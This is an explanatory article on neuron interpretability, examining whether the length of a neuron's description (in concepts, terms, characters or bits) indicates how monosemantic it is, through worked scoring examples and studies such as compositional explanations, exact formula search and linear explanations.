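# Description length and monosemanticity: what the length of a neuron's description says about the neuron

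## What is a neuron description, and what makes a neuron monosemantic?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned by looking at its internals as well as its outputs. Much of this work is done one neuron at a time. A researcher or, increasingly, a language model looks at the inputs that activate a neuron and writes down what they have in common. This is called a neuron description, or an "explanation" in some papers. It can be a phrase such as "the front of a car", a logical formula built from labelled concepts, or a weighted list of concepts like those in Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024).

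Describing a neuron seems to take anywhere from one word to a list. Several research groups therefore report how long their descriptions are, on the theory that length is related to how many different things a neuron responds to. Whether this holds depends on how people write, score and measure the descriptions.

### Activations and the probing dataset

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input.

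In an image network, the unit that researchers describe is often a channel, which does the same arithmetic at every position in a grid over the image. Averaging its values over the grid gives one activation per image. In a language model, a neuron has one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit more generally as any function that turns an input into a single number. Their definition covers both single neurons and features, which are directions in a network's activations that researchers treat as units.

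Researchers can learn almost nothing about a neuron from one activation, so they run the network on a large collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, and record the neuron's activation on each. For $n$ inputs this gives a list of $n$ numbers, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and a description is an attempt to account for that list in terms a person can understand. If the probing dataset contains no cars, researchers can't use it to discover that a neuron responds to cars. Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a description on inputs that weren't used to write it, since otherwise the description may fit accidents of the sample.

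### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one meaning, and a polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated ones. The textbook example of a polysemantic neuron, used in AISafety.info's introduction to the topic, is a neuron in an image network that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The neuron may be responding to a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. If so, it should also activate on snakes and ferrets. One can test this by generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and checking whether any show snakes or ferrets. According to AISafety.info, researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars.

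The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading the properties across shared neurons. Properties that share a neuron can interfere with each other, but they rarely do if most of them are absent from most inputs.

### Matching a description to the activations

To score a description, researchers turn it into a second list of numbers. Descriptions are built from concepts, which are properties an input may have, such as "dog" or "snow". The concept set is the list of concepts a given method may use. For the concept "cat", the list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ has a 1 for each input that contains a cat and a 0 for each that doesn't. These values may come from a labelled dataset, human raters or another model. The score measures how well $c$ matches $a$, and the quality of this match is called fidelity. Oikarinen and colleagues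 show that 19 existing evaluation methods, though they look very different, all compare two such lists.

Here is an invented example with six images and a neuron that resembles the cat-and-car one.

| Image | Activation | "cat" | "cat OR car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Front of a car | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat in a garden | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 0 | 0 |

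Intersection over union (IoU) needs a yes-or-no answer to whether the neuron is active, so it needs a threshold. Say that any activation above 2 counts, which makes the neuron active on the first three images. IoU is then the number of images where neuron and concept are both present, divided by the number where at least one of them is. For "cat" both are present on two images and at least one on three, so the IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. For "cat OR car" it is 3/3, a perfect 1. (Network Dissection, a well-known 2017 method for image networks, makes the same calculation over pixels instead of whole images.)

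The Pearson correlation needs no threshold. It measures how closely two lists rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages of the two lists. The average activation in the example is 2, so the deviations from it are 3, 2, 1, −2, −2 and −2, and their squares add up to 26. The "cat" column has an average of 1/3, and its squared deviations add up to 4/3. The products of the paired deviations add up to 4. That gives $r = 4/\sqrt{26 \times 4/3} \approx 0.68$. The same steps for "cat OR car" give $6/\sqrt{26 \times 3/2} \approx 0.96$. The second figure falls short of 1 because a column of ones and zeros cannot reproduce the differences between 5, 4 and 3.

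AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting half. A useless description gets about 0.5. Pairing each of the two cat images with each of the four others makes eight pairs. The cat image has the higher activation in seven of them (the cat in the garden has a lower activation than the car), so the AUC is 7/8, or about 0.88. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "inverse AUC".

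With two more descriptions added, the scores are:

| Description | Concepts | IoU | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| car | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| cat OR car | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Free-text descriptions are scored slightly differently, by simulation, because nobody has labelled every input for "words that introduce a comparison". A second model, the simulator, is given the neuron's description but no other information about the neuron, and predicts its activation on each input. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 for the six images above gets the same score as one that predicts 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The method began with language models, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*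 later applied it to image networks, using the model SigLIP as the simulator.

### Why length might matter, and how to count it

In the table, no single concept correlates well with the neuron's activations, but two concepts together correlate very well. Suppose instead that the neuron had not responded to the car, so that its second activation was 0 rather than 4. Then "cat" alone would have a correlation of 0.96, and adding "OR car" would lower it to 0.68. This is the intuition behind using description length as a measure. A method that adds concepts only when they improve the fit should produce short descriptions for monosemantic neurons, which have one meaning, and longer ones for polysemantic neurons, which have several. This is consistent with what Oikarinen and colleagues call a popular model of polysemanticity, in which a neuron's activation is an OR of different concepts.

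The intuition depends on the concept set having the right entries. Oikarinen and colleagues give a six-image example in which a neuron activates on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" has an IoU of 1 and "dog" only 0.67. Without "pet" in the concept set, the description needs to be "dog OR cat" to reach an IoU of 1, which is twice as long even though the neuron hasn't changed.

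Papers also differ in what they count:

- Concepts. "Cat OR car" has length 2. This is the unit to assume below unless another is named.
- Terms of a formula, which count a concept every time it appears. "(Cat AND indoors) OR (car AND indoors)" has four terms but only three distinct concepts, and the equivalent "(cat OR car) AND indoors" has three terms. So the count depends partly on how well someone has simplified the formula.
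- Characters, the easy choice for free text. "Siberian husky" has 14 characters and "dog" has 3, although the longer description is the narrower one and both name a single concept.
- Bits, the number of yes-or-no choices it takes to single out a description from all those available. With 1,024 concepts to choose from, naming one takes 10 bits (because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$) and naming two in order takes 20. With about a million concepts, naming just one takes 20.

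Description lengths can be compared only if they are in the same unit. If that unit is bits, the methods must also draw from the same set of possible descriptions.

### How far short descriptions got in 2023

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published the largest early test of short descriptions, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 was given text excerpts with a neuron's activations on them and wrote a short description. It then used the description to simulate the neuron's activations, and the description's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

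Most of the scores were poor. The average was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. In its summary of the study, OpenAI reports a little over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. Later writers quote the finding that the descriptions captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. "Variance" here means the spread in a neuron's activations. The share of it that a prediction accounts for, after the best rescaling, is the square of the correlation, so half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

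Even that 1.7% is probably generous because of how the scored excerpts were chosen. Neurons are quiet most of the time, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any strong activations. The OpenAI team therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, which mix random excerpts with the ones that activate the neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call these scores more encouraging than those from random text alone. They also report that a top-and-random score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. The remaining 1.5% or so is close enough to 1.7% to suggest that the count of 5,203 is also based on top-and-random scores.

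The other 98% of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. OpenAI says a neuron may be impossible to describe succinctly because it is polysemantic, or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than humans did, so some neurons may have a good short description that GPT-4 missed.

Another experiment in the study helps separate these possibilities. The team searched for directions in the activations that GPT-4 could describe well, adjusting each direction to raise its score. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of the gap arises because the search optimised the same score used in the comparison. But the same model described both the directions and the neurons, and it did far better on the directions,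 so its limitations can't fully explain the neurons' low scores.

One of the two main responses is to keep the neuron and describe it more fully. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods which write a description in a single pass don't work well for neurons that respond to several concepts. Their system breaks a neuron's activations into small semantic components, groups these into distinct meanings, and uses the neuron's activations to revise the description of each meaning. They report significantly higher correlations than with single-pass methods.

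The other response is to describe units other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning and so needs only a short description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its features were more monosemantic than neurons, but according to AISafety.info, some researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, are more sceptical about how useful sparse autoencoders are as a solution to polysemanticity.

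## How much better do longer logical descriptions fit a neuron?

In the cat-and-car example, adding a second concept raised the IoU from 0.67 to a perfect 1. Descriptions fit real neurons much less neatly. Network Dissection had given each neuron the one concept that matched it best. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let the description grow into a logical formula that could contain ten or more concepts, and measured how the fit changed.

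### How the search builds a formula

Their main test case was ResNet-18, a fairly small image network trained to recognise types of scene in Places365 photographs. They described the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The probing dataset was ADE20K, photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. Its 1,105 concepts include whole scenes ("bullring"), objects ("bed"), parts of objects and colours.

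For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Stretch the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, so that every pixel has an activation. Count the unit as active on the top 0.5% of pixels across the dataset and as inactive on the rest.
2. Compute the IoU between the active pixels and each concept, and keep the ten best concepts.
3. Join each of these to every concept in the concept set, using AND, OR or AND NOT. Compute the IoU of each new formula and keep the ten best.
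4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach a maximum length, N. Return the formula with the highest IoU.

This is a beam search with a beam width of ten. With N = 1, it is the same as Network Dissection. N is the only limit on a description's length, because the score doesn't penalize using more concepts.

The threshold in step 1 discards a lot of information, since a formula only has to account for where the strongest activations are. Later methods recover some of it. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) uses separate formulas for separate ranges of activation, and linear explanations give each concept a weight instead of a yes or no.

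### From one concept to ten

The mean IoU over the 512 units rose 68%, from 0.059 at N = 1 to 0.099 at N = 10. It barely changes beyond ten concepts, so Mu and Andreas used length-10 formulas for the rest of their analysis of this network.

Even 0.099 is a loose fit. If a formula and a neuron cover equally many pixels, the neuron is active on about 11% of the formula's pixels at an IoU of 0.059, and about 18% at 0.099. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026), researchers commonly treat a unit as uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04. Some of the shortfall comes from the threshold, which makes a unit active on only 0.5% of pixels. A concept that covers 5% of pixels therefore can't score above 0.1, even if the unit is active only within that concept. Mu and Andreas suggest other causes: noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron,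 and concepts missing from the dataset.

In unit 106, for example, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula uses OR to join eight sports venues, including tennis courts, pitches and baseball stadiums, and AND NOT to exclude football fields and railings.

Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields, so "bullring" was too narrow. The correct description is also short, at least in English, but the search needed ten concepts because it had to build "sports field" from individual types of field. The first two additions raise the IoU by about 0.07, and the remaining seven raise it by about 0.05 in total.

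Longer formulas are also more likely to be unique to one neuron. At N = 1, 15 neurons share the description "pool table" and another 12 share "house". At N = 3, 97% of the formulas belong to just one neuron, and at N = 10 all of them do. Some of this increase would occur with any neurons, since two searches are unlikely to end on the same ten concepts in the same arrangement.

The second network was a language model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The concepts used to describe its neurons are properties of the sentence pair, such as "the hypothesis contains the word 'nobody'" or "the premise contains a singular noun". A neuron counts as active when its activation is above zero. The mean IoU for this network kept rising past N = 30.

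Descriptions with a high IoU weren't always understandable, though. For unit 473, a five-concept formula has an IoU of 0.586, far higher than for typical units in the image network. The formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Mu and Andreas label this neuron "unclear". Almost every premise has a noun, so the formula is probably true of most sentence pairs, and a formula like that will score well for any neuron that is active most of the time.

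### Do polysemantic neurons get longer formulas?

To find out what kinds of neurons the formulas described, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 image units by hand, together with their length-10 formulas. They judged that 40 of them (31%) were polysemantic. The other 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination:

- In 50 units, the concepts had related names, for example several words to do with bathrooms or towers.
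- In 28 units, the concepts looked alike but had unrelated names. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, and the concept set has no entry for vertical rails.
- In 10 units, the formula narrowed a concept with AND NOT. One of these was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The polysemantic and the meaningful units had formulas of the same maximum length, so counting concepts can't separate them. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks exactly like the description of a polysemantic neuron, and someone has to look at the pictures to see that the neuron isn't one.

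The paper's appendix lists the first 40 units in order, so they weren't selected for their results. Four of these units are shown below, and all use the full ten terms at N = 10.

| Unit | Judgement by hand | Formula at N = 3 | IoU at N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | One meaning: bridges | river OR bridge OR rope bridge | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| 38 | One visual pattern: things on grass | lighthouse OR bullring OR batters box | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
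| 13 | Polysemantic: islands, canopies, others | islet OR cavern OR canopy | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 16 | Polysemantic: gyms, windmills, others | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

The scores are as hard to tell apart as the lengths. Unit 16 looks monosemantic at N = 3 because all three concepts are indoor sports venues, but windmills appear in the longer formula.

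A few formulas in the list have fewer than ten terms, presumably because adding another did not improve the fit. The formula for fields of plants (unit 7) has five terms and the one for porches (unit 30) has six, as one would hope for neurons with one meaning. But the formula for unit 31, which is labelled polysemantic, has only seven.

If polysemantic neurons need more concepts, extra concepts should help them more than they help other neurons. The published scores allow a rough check on 37 of the 40 units, of which 13 have the label "polysemantic" and 24 have a coherent one. Between N = 1 and N = 3, the average IoU rises from 0.048 to 0.068 for the polysemantic units (42%) and from 0.059 to 0.088 for the coherent ones (49%). Putting the other three units in either group doesn't change the order. This sample is much too small to show that coherent neurons gain more, but it shows no sign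 of the larger gain for polysemantic neurons that the intuition about length predicts.

Some of the length is also redundant. The formula for unit 26 (aqueducts) consists of ten terms joined by OR, and both "aqueduct" and "viaduct" occur twice. Repeating a term in a chain of ORs changes nothing, so the formula has only eight distinct concepts, and two of those are "arcade" and "arcades". In other formulas, a repeated term changes what the formula matches. The formula for unit 25 (empty corridors) starts with "corridor", later excludes door frames, and ends with "OR corridor", which puts back the door frames that are in corridors.

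Unit 32 is labeled "red things", and its best single concept is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. At N = 3 the search drops "red" and returns "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.058. The search selects the longer formula because it overlaps slightly better with the active pixels, though a person would probably prefer "red".

### How much of the gain is automatic?

The best formula of up to ten concepts can't have a lower IoU than the best single concept, because single concepts are among the candidates at N = 10 too. So the curve could only go up or stay flat. The number of candidates also grows very quickly. Suppose that a formula adds one new concept at a time, with three ways of joining it on. With $C$ concepts, there are then

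$$3^{k-1} \times C \times (C-1) \times \dots \times (C-k+1)$$

formulas of length $k$, counting different orders separately. For 1,105 concepts, this is 1,105 formulas of length 1, about 3.7 million of length 2 and about 12 billion of length 3. Beam search tries only a tiny fraction of these, but it goes straight for the ones with a high IoU, and some of those will match the active pixels by accident.

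Mu and Andreas chose each formula for its IoU on the probing dataset and then reported that same IoU, so they don't report scores on images that the search hadn't used. They give a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the increase from 0.059 to 0.099, which rules out chance variation between neurons as the cause but doesn't measure how much of the increase would remain on new images. An easy way to measure that would be to run the search on half of ADE20K and plot the curve for the other half. If the extra concepts mostly fit accidents of the first half, that curve would flatten early or turn down.

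Accidental matches are a greater risk in the language network. There are about 4,000 concepts for individual words alone, the probing dataset contains 10,000 sentence pairs, and some neurons are active on as few as 500 of them. Adding "OR" and a rare word that happens to occur in a few of the pairs that activate a neuron will nearly always raise the IoU a little. That may be why the curve is still rising at N = 30, although the neurons may also actually respond to long lists of words.

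Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) also point out, in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, that compositional formulas score higher "by design", since the search maximises the same IoU used to compare descriptions. In their tests, three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of the units in ResNet-18, and for practically all units in three other networks. Their alternative score, detection accuracy, is the share of images containing the described thing in which the unit is active somewhere on that thing. By this score, the single concept was better for 56% of the ResNet-18 units and the three-concept formula for 43%. As they increased the formula length from one to ten, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell.

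They also tried detection accuracy as a stopping rule. Beam search still ranked formulas by IoU, but it stopped when a longer formula didn't improve detection accuracy. With this rule, 245 of the 512 units kept a one-concept description. They inspected these and judged that in 179 of them the single concept summed up what the longer formula had listed. The units with longer descriptions still included both polysemantic units and units with one meaning that took several concepts to express.

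The answer is different again when fit is measured by AUC. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) searched for the formulas with the highest AUC, at lengths from one to five, for 50 random neurons from each of four image networks. When they put no lower limit on how many images a formula had to cover, the best description was typically a single class of object. Longer formulas helped only when the description had to cover a larger share of the images. This makes sense because leaving out a class barely lowers AUC. Their dataset had 50,000 images, with 50 in each class. If a neuron responds to three classes and the description names only one, the 100 strongly activating images it leaves out are 0.2% of the images outside the named class, so leaving them out lowers AUC by at most about 0.002.

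So a longer description that raises IoU may raise other scores by a different amount, or lower them. The extra concepts may still be meaningful, because detection accuracy and AUC have their own bias. A description can do well on either while leaving out most of what activates the neuron.

Mu and Andreas found better evidence that the extra concepts are real, at least for some neurons, by editing images. One unit that contributes heavily to the prediction "swimming hole" has a formula that means water that isn't blue. When they turned the water in a picture blue, ResNet-18 predicted "grotto" instead, and so did several other networks. Another unit contributes to the prediction "clean room", and its formula includes ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". A one-word label for either unit would have given no reason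 to try these edits. But the examples are hand-picked, and the igloo edit didn't work on the other networks.

### How often beam search misses the best formula

Overfitting would make the longer formulas look better than they are. Beam search can have the opposite effect, because it may miss the best formula. It builds formulas step by step and keeps only the leading candidates, so it can't find a good three-concept formula if the first two concepts look unpromising together. It also can't go back and change how it joined earlier concepts.

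Until recently nobody knew how much this mattered, since checking every formula would take far too long. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to identify the best formula without checking them all. Their algorithm computes upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could reach as more concepts are added. It explores the partial formula with the highest upper limit first. It discards a partial formula, and every formula that extends it, if its upper limit is below the lower limit of another. When there are no partial formulas left to explore, the best formula found is the best overall.

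The limits take little compute because the algorithm separates pixels that have a single concept from pixels that have several. It can calculate the effect of AND, OR and AND NOT exactly for the single-concept pixels, so it only needs estimates for the others. The whole search took about 96 minutes per unit for ResNet-18, roughly the same as an ordinary beam search on the same machine.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on 50 random units from each of three networks, with a maximum length of three, a beam width of five, and a concept set in which many concepts overlap. The IoU columns are averages over the units for which the two searches returned different formulas.

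| Network | Units with a different formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search misses the best formula fairly often, but in the units where the formulas differ, the best one improves on beam search's by only around 5 to 7%. That is much less than the 68% gain that Mu and Andreas found between one concept and ten. Their curve may slightly understate this gain, because the search is exhaustive at N = 1 but can miss the best formula at longer lengths. The size of any shortfall at N = 10 is unknown because the comparison stops at three concepts.

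The formula that beam search finds can differ from the best one more seriously in meaning than in score. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Both use the same three concepts, but only the best formula includes sinks of any colour.

Sometimes the scores are equal too. Beam search described another unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such examples to support this. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the dataset.

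### Adding concepts to the list

Even a thorough search can only use concepts that are in the concept set. This is why "vertical rails" was described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". One could add the missing concept, but with a dataset like ADE20K someone would have to mark the rails in thousands of photographs.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use a segmentation model for this job, a network that marks the pixels belonging to each object in an image. Their model, CAT-Seg, accepts any list of names, including names that were not in its training data. The user writes the list, CAT-Seg marks the pixels, and a beam search builds formulas of up to three concepts as before. If the formulas look wrong, the user can change the list and run the search again.

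They first checked whether the model's markings were good enough to replace human ones, again using ResNet-18 and ADE20K. For the range with the highest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's markings and 0.070 with the human ones. For the lowest range, it was 0.212 with the model's markings and 0.219 with the human ones. These scores are similar but not strictly comparable, because each is measured against its own set of markings. The formulas often differed, and in the highest range the two approaches shared only 56% of their concepts. Sometimes the formulas used different names for much the same thing, such as "CD player" and "video player".

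Being free to choose the concepts matters more for specialised networks. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a network that identifies bird species, for which they had no suitable human annotations. Describing its neurons with the photographs and concepts of ADE20K gave absurd results, such as a close match with "pool table" (an IoU of 0.328). With a list of bird species, colours and body parts, the descriptions were about birds. In a study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in each description were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 4.30 with the bird list and 1.51 with ADE20K. For the scene network, the choice of method made little difference (3.34 and 3.13).

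Another neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such concept and the description was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the search used them and the IoU rose. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this kind of editing is safe because the search uses a new concept only if it fits better than the old ones. That protects against bad suggestions, but not against overfitting. The user adds concepts after looking at the images that activate the neuron, and the IoU is then measured on the same images, so a higher score is once again partly automatic.

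An open vocabulary could in principle shorten many descriptions without any change in the neurons. Mu and Andreas inspected units by hand and found that, for 28 of the 88 meaningful ones, the concepts in the description shared a visual pattern that the concept set couldn't name. A single new entry might replace three or more old ones. But segmentation models learn mainly to find objects, and La Rosa and Gilpin report that they still can't detect some visual patterns. For now, a description may have to list cradles, buses and fire escapes in place of "vertical rails".

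## How can a method give each neuron only as many concepts as it needs?

Mu and Andreas set a maximum length before their search began, and most of their formulas used all of it. Because the researchers chose that length, it doesn't tell us much about the neuron. A fixed length also encourages adding unnecessary concepts. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to help describe neurons, tested joining the three best concepts for every neuron. This raised the scores, but the paper kept the single-concept version as its main method because the longer descriptions could be overly complicated or consist of synonyms.

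The method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* lets the length vary. Each description is a weighted list of concepts, and a concept joins the list only if it raises the correlation with the neuron's activations by a set amount, the tolerance. Here is the description of a neuron that Oikarinen and Weng picked at random from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset:

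$$2.12 \times \text{lemur} + 1.19 \times \text{beverage} + 0.36 \times \text{mammal} + 0.44$$

The last number is a constant. A lemur is also a mammal, so the predicted activation for a photograph of a lemur is 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92. The prediction is 0.80 for any other mammal, 1.63 for a drink, and 0.44 for a photograph with none of the three. These are predicted averages, and the neuron's strongest activations are above 5.

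### Estimating which concepts an image contains

The method starts with a table that has a row for every concept and a column for every image in the probing dataset. Each entry, $P_{ji}$, is the probability that concept $j$ is present in image $i$. Oikarinen and Weng fill in the table in two ways.

If people have already labelled the images, the entries are ones and zeros. For ImageNet, Oikarinen and Weng add broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. This is why the description above includes "mammal".

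Otherwise they use SigLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors, which are similar when the image and text match. They take the dot product of the vectors, rescale it with two constants, and pass it through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They choose the constants so that the results match the ImageNet labels as closely as possible. The sigmoid matters because it treats each concept separately. Many similar models instead use a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all concepts add up to 1, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa could not score close to 1 for both "dog" and "sofa".

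With SigLIP, the concept set can include things nobody has labelled. Oikarinen and Weng use about 8,400 concepts from class names, the labels of an older dataset and a list of common English nouns. They leave out concepts that SigLIP barely detects in any of the images.

The source of the table affects the length of the description. At the same tolerance, the lemur neuron has three concepts when the table comes from labels and six when it comes from SigLIP: cup, lemur, Newfoundland dog, spitz, angora and mammal.

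### Choosing the concepts

Oikarinen and Weng split the images at random into a training set (70%), a validation set (10%) and a test set (20%). On the training images they fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activation $a_i$ from all the concepts at once, by choosing the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(a_i - \sum_j w_j P_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\Big(0.99\sum_j |w_j| + 0.005\sum_j w_j^2\Big)$$

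The first part is the prediction error. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and the sum of absolute values in it pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts with a weight. In principle one could raise $\lambda$ until only a handful remained, but Oikarinen and Weng found this hard and unstable when they wanted around five concepts per neuron. They therefore use the regression only to rank the concepts, and build the description with a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never undoes it:

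1. Take the ten concepts with the highest weights, skipping any that the search has already chosen or rejected.
2. For each of the ten, fit a small regression on the training images, using that concept together with the ones already chosen. Compute the correlation between its predictions and the real activations on the validation images.
3. Add the concept that gives the highest correlation, as long as this is at least 0.02 higher than before. Reject for good every candidate that falls short of this.
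4. Repeat until the description has ten concepts or none of the ten candidates is good enough.

The final weights come from a regression that uses only the chosen concepts and has no penalty. Refitting is necessary because the penalty shrinks all the weights, including those of the concepts that matter. Each regression is small enough to run in a fraction of a second.

Permanently rejecting concepts saves time but can lose useful ones. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs except spaniels. "Spaniel" is nearly useless as a first concept, so the search may reject it in the first round. "Spaniel" would help once "dog" is in the description, but the search won't try it again.

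Greedy search does little for accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng also tried skipping it and keeping the top four or five concepts from the first regression, with refitted weights. For ResNet-50 with labels, the top four gave a slightly higher average correlation than greedy search, with fewer concepts on average. With SigLIP, the top five did about as well as greedy search, and the top four did worse. Oikarinen and Weng call these results mixed. They still prefer greedy search because it can give complex neurons longer descriptions than monosemantic ones, so the case for it depends on whether a description's length reflects how monosemantic the neuron is.

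### Scoring with a different model

The method uses the correlation on the validation images to determine when to stop. The scores that Oikarinen and Weng report come instead from simulation on the test images, with a larger SigLIP model than the one used in writing the descriptions. The simulator predicts an activation by estimating the probability of each concept in the description, multiplying each probability by the concept's weight and adding up the results.

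A separate simulator helps prevent misleading descriptions from scoring well. If one model both wrote descriptions and predicted activations from them, it could misunderstand the word "crane" in the same way both times and get a high score for a description that would mislead a person. Two SigLIP models may still share some misunderstandings. When Oikarinen and Weng switched to a simulator from the older CLIP family, scores for the SigLIP-based descriptions fell more than any others, though they were still the highest.

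### What the tolerance does to the length

Consider an invented neuron whose validation correlation rises as follows, with no improvement after the fourth concept:

| Concepts | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The description has four concepts at a tolerance of 0.005, three at 0.02, and two at 0.05. All three lengths are correct for the same neuron, so a length means little without the tolerance. Oikarinen and Weng suggest tuning the tolerance for each model if someone wants more similar lengths, but then the lengths could no longer be used to compare the models.

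The correlation starts from zero, and every concept, including the first, has to raise it by at least 0.02. A description with $n$ concepts therefore has a validation correlation of at least $0.02n$, or 0.20 for ten concepts. If the best correlation a neuron can reach is 0.05, its description will have at most two concepts, however many things the neuron responds to.

The effect is larger than this limit suggests, because gains usually shrink as a description grows. Suppose that a neuron responds equally strongly to ten unrelated concepts, all equally rare, and that hardly any image contains two of them. Each concept then explains about a tenth of the variance that all ten explain together. If the correlation with all ten is $R$, the correlation with $m$ of them is about $R\sqrt{m/10}$. At a tolerance of 0.02, this gives:

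| Correlation with all ten concepts ($R$) | Concepts in the description |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

For $R = 0.3$, the sixth concept adds 0.0202 and the seventh would add only 0.0186. The neuron has ten meanings in every row, and the rows differ only in how much of its activity the concepts can account for. That amount depends on noise in the neuron, gaps in the concept set and SigLIP errors. A one-concept description may therefore belong to a neuron with one meaning or to a neuron that the method can barely describe.

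The tolerance also has an uneven effect, because the same increase in correlation requires explaining more additional variance when the correlation is already high. Going from 0.10 to 0.12 adds $0.12^2 - 0.10^2 = 0.0044$, or 0.44% of the variance, while going from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.0204, or about 2%. A concept that explains an additional 1% of the variance raises a correlation of 0.10 to 0.14 and is included, but it raises a correlation of 0.50 only to 0.51 and is left out. The method is therefore more likely to miss minor meanings of neurons that it otherwise describes well.

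Setting the tolerance in terms of variance instead would make the problem worse for poorly described neurons. In the row with $R = 0.3$, each of the ten concepts explains 0.9% of the variance, so a tolerance of 1% would reject all of them.

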